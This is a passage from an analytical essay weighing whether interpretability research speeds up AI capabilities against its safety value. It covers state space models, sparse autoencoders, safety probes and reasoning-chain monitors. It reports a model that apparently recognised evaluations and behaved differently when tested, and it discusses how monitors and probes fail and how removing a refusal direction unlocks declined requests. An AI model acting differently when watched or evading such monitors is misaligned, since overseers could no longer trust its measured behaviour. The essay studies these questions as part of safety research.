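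The case study predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art and would not speed up AI much. Attention remains central to the largest language models. But Tri Dao, a lead author of H3, later developed the state space model Mamba with Albert Gu, and companies including Nvidia have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Chan's view that such advances did not reach leading models is therefore weaker for state space models than for the other cases he had in mind, although their later success reveals little about how much research on induction heads contributed to them.

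H3 would probably have appeared without the interpretability research, perhaps somewhat later. Everyone in the field knew that attention took a lot of compute on long texts. The "Hippo" in its name comes from HiPPO, work on state space models that began before Anthropic published its paper. A team comparing its model with attention would also have noticed that the model failed to recall earlier tokens, because recall affects ordinary language tasks. Anthropic's paper may have saved the team some time in finding out why. Acknowledgements don't show how much, since authors thank work that merely encouraged them and sometimes forget work that helped.

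Safety research outside interpretability may also speed up capabilities. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that ARC Evals, an organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities, may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps. Because others were already building similar tools, the commenter guessed that this had sped up progress by no more than a few weeks. A similar guess seems reasonable for H3. The example most often cited against interpretability comes from research on how attention copies text, not on reasoning.

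An interpretability finding can also spill over into capabilities by changing how developers train models, even if the final model contains no interpretability tool. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page from Stanford University, gives the general example of sustained study of attention, including outlier values and attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning), which led to "numerous fundamental improvements". The page counts this study as interpretability, although much of it may have been informal analysis and trial and error. Under a stricter definition, much of it would count as ordinary engineering. For reasoning, the equivalent would be a length reward suggested by a probe's finding, but developers can reach similar recipes without probes, as Step-GRPO and the text classifier of Chen, Zhou and Hu showed. This indirect route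 is plausible for reasoning, but its best example comes from the study of attention.

### Three kinds of research compared

The table compares reasoning interpretability with feature-level research and safety-property research. Feature-level research is mainly work on sparse autoencoders. In safety-property research, researchers look for something specific in a model's activations, such as a sign of deception or a direction that makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request.

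| | Reasoning | Features (sparse autoencoders) | Safety properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Tokens and accuracy | How well the features reproduce the activations, and how readable they are | How well a probe detects the property, or how far a direction changes it |
| Published capability use | Early exit and steering for shorter chains; no known use in a deployed model | None established | None for deception; probes for hallucination could improve products |
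| Substitute without the method | Strong: length penalties, prompts and output probabilities | Strong for known concepts: simple probes and prompting | Mixed: monitors that read text, more realistic tests, better training data |
| Safety use | Checking whether the written reasoning explains the answer | Suggesting explanations nobody had thought of | Cheap monitors, and tests that a model does not recognise as tests |

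In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why feature-level research had little practical effect. His team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of the year it tried to improve their scores for reproducing a model's activations. He says he learned little from this. When the team looked at what the features were useful for, it found that they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but worked less well than linear probes and steering vectors for detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. Kantamneni and colleagues' tests suggest the same.

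Based on that record, capability spillover from sparse autoencoders looks small so far, because a developer who wants a particular change has simpler tools. The closest example to a commercial use that Google DeepMind's team mentions is an analysis of chat responses from xAI's Grok-4. The researchers ran open models on the responses, applied sparse autoencoders to the resulting activations, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious compared with other leading models. A company could use such an analysis to adjust its own product. The natural black-box substitute would be to ask another language model to read the responses.

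Among the three kinds, safety-property research has the weakest link to general performance. Removing a direction for refusal makes an open model answer requests its developer trained it to decline, which can be dangerous, but it does not make the model better at mathematics or programming. Hallucination probes, which detect when a model makes things up, are a partial exception, because a chatbot that makes fewer things up is both safer and easier to sell.

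Research on safety properties could also spread dangerous abilities without raising general ones. One commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* worried about studies of when models show situational awareness (knowledge of their own circumstances, such as whether they are being tested). Someone could use the results to strengthen that awareness. Ordinary benchmarks would not detect the change, so Dan H's test would miss it unless researchers added a metric for situational awareness.

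The strongest example of a safety gain is also in this group. According to Nanda, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on its tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. The researchers computed a steering vector from the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and used it to suppress the model's awareness of the test so that they could measure its behaviour again. The black-box alternative is to write more realistic tests, which Google DeepMind's team expects to help in the short term but probably to fail once models recognise them as tests.

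In another exchange under the case study, one commenter argued that interpretability probably does net harm, because anyone can use an advance for either capabilities or alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), more people work on capabilities, and capabilities are easier to improve. Another pointed out that this does not follow. Capabilities may be easier to improve because many methods already work, in which case one more adds little, while the first method that works on a problem nobody can yet solve adds a great deal.

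Token efficiency resembles the easy goal. If a developer can choose among black-box methods that cut thinking by 50%, 55% and 60% at the same accuracy, an interpretability method that cuts it by 58% adds nothing. Suppressing a model's awareness of a test resembles the hard goal, because the developer had few alternatives when the steering vector worked. This suggests that reasoning interpretability produces more capability papers than the other two kinds but adds little to the models developers build. It is uncertain whether a probe still saves tokens on a model trained for brevity. If it does, reasoning interpretability would have the largest real spillover of the three.

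### What reasoning probes offer for safety

A fair comparison also has to count the research's benefits. Developers can watch for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Google DeepMind's team considers the chain surprisingly helpful and faithful, especially on the most complex tasks, but warns that changes in training could break this. Reading the chain is useful only if it reflects how the model reaches its answer.

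Reasoning probes can test whether the written reasoning determined the answer. The *Reasoning Theater* probe could cut most of the thinking on MMLU with little loss in accuracy, so the model's activations usually indicated its answer long before the written reasoning ended. Scalena and colleagues' probe is designed to find the point at which a model commits to its answer. Text after that point may still explain the answer, but it didn't determine it. Someone who reads a long passage of apparent doubt there could wrongly conclude that the model might still have changed its answer.

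By the standard this comparison applies to token savings, though, much of this safety finding also has a black-box substitute. Scalena and colleagues produced the labels for their probe by forcing the model to answer after every sentence and reading the output probabilities. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that about half of all tokens come after the answer last changes. The general finding that models keep writing after deciding therefore doesn't depend on probes. Probes make it practical to check for this on every request, because they reuse activations the model has already computed.

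Probes' mistakes also matter less for monitoring than for early exit. In early exit, a false alarm can cut off reasoning that the model needs, and Scalena and colleagues' probe gave false alarms on up to 21% of chains from unfamiliar benchmarks. A monitor can check each alarm by forcing the model to answer at that point. For 1,000 chains of 100 sentences each, forcing an answer after every sentence would take 100,000 extra answers. Forcing one only when the probe fires would take about 1,000, plus a few hundred for chains where the first alarm was false and the monitor has to check a later one.

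It is less clear how much such a monitor would reveal about dangerous behaviour. When a model's activations already encode the answer to an easy multiple-choice question, a long explanation is wasteful but not deceptive. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the final answer is short and easy to check. A developer worried about sabotage would need to detect harmful plans, and a probe trained on correct and incorrect sums may not do that. The *Pando* results suggest that activations can help when a model's explanations are misleading, but that experiment did not test reasoning probes.

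Some of the most useful safety research on reasoning does not read activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a way to measure how much a sentence in a chain matters. Researchers restart the model many times from just before and just after the sentence, and compare how often it reaches the right answer. If the model is right in 40 of 100 attempts from before the sentence and 85 of 100 from after it, the sentence added 45 percentage points. The team counts this as interpretability, but it fits the definition of a black-box method used here. Li, Li and colleagues use a similar measurement to find and penalise the chunks of a chain that contribute least. Whether or not they took the idea from safety research, developers can use the same measurement to decide which steps to delete as safety researchers can use to decide which to examine.

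Using a probe for efficiency can also make it less useful for safety. If developers reward a model according to its activations, the model may learn to produce activations that earn the reward without reasoning any better. Google DeepMind's team warns that any method of influencing training through a model's internals will break under enough training pressure. Han, Shan and colleagues' reward model applies this kind of pressure because it scores reasoning from activations. Using a probe at run time to stop reasoning early does not, because the model never trains on the probe's output. Both approaches shorten the reasoning, as length penalties do, so people have less text to check.

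If models stopped reasoning in words, the safety value of reasoning interpretability would grow much more than its capability value. Google DeepMind's team thinks the field will probably move to models that pass vectors from step to step, because a vector can carry much more information than a token. Monitors could then no longer read the chain of thought as text, so safety researchers would lose their main black-box substitute for interpretability and would need interpretability to translate the reasoning. Developers would keep their substitute, a length penalty, because a program can count steps without understanding them.
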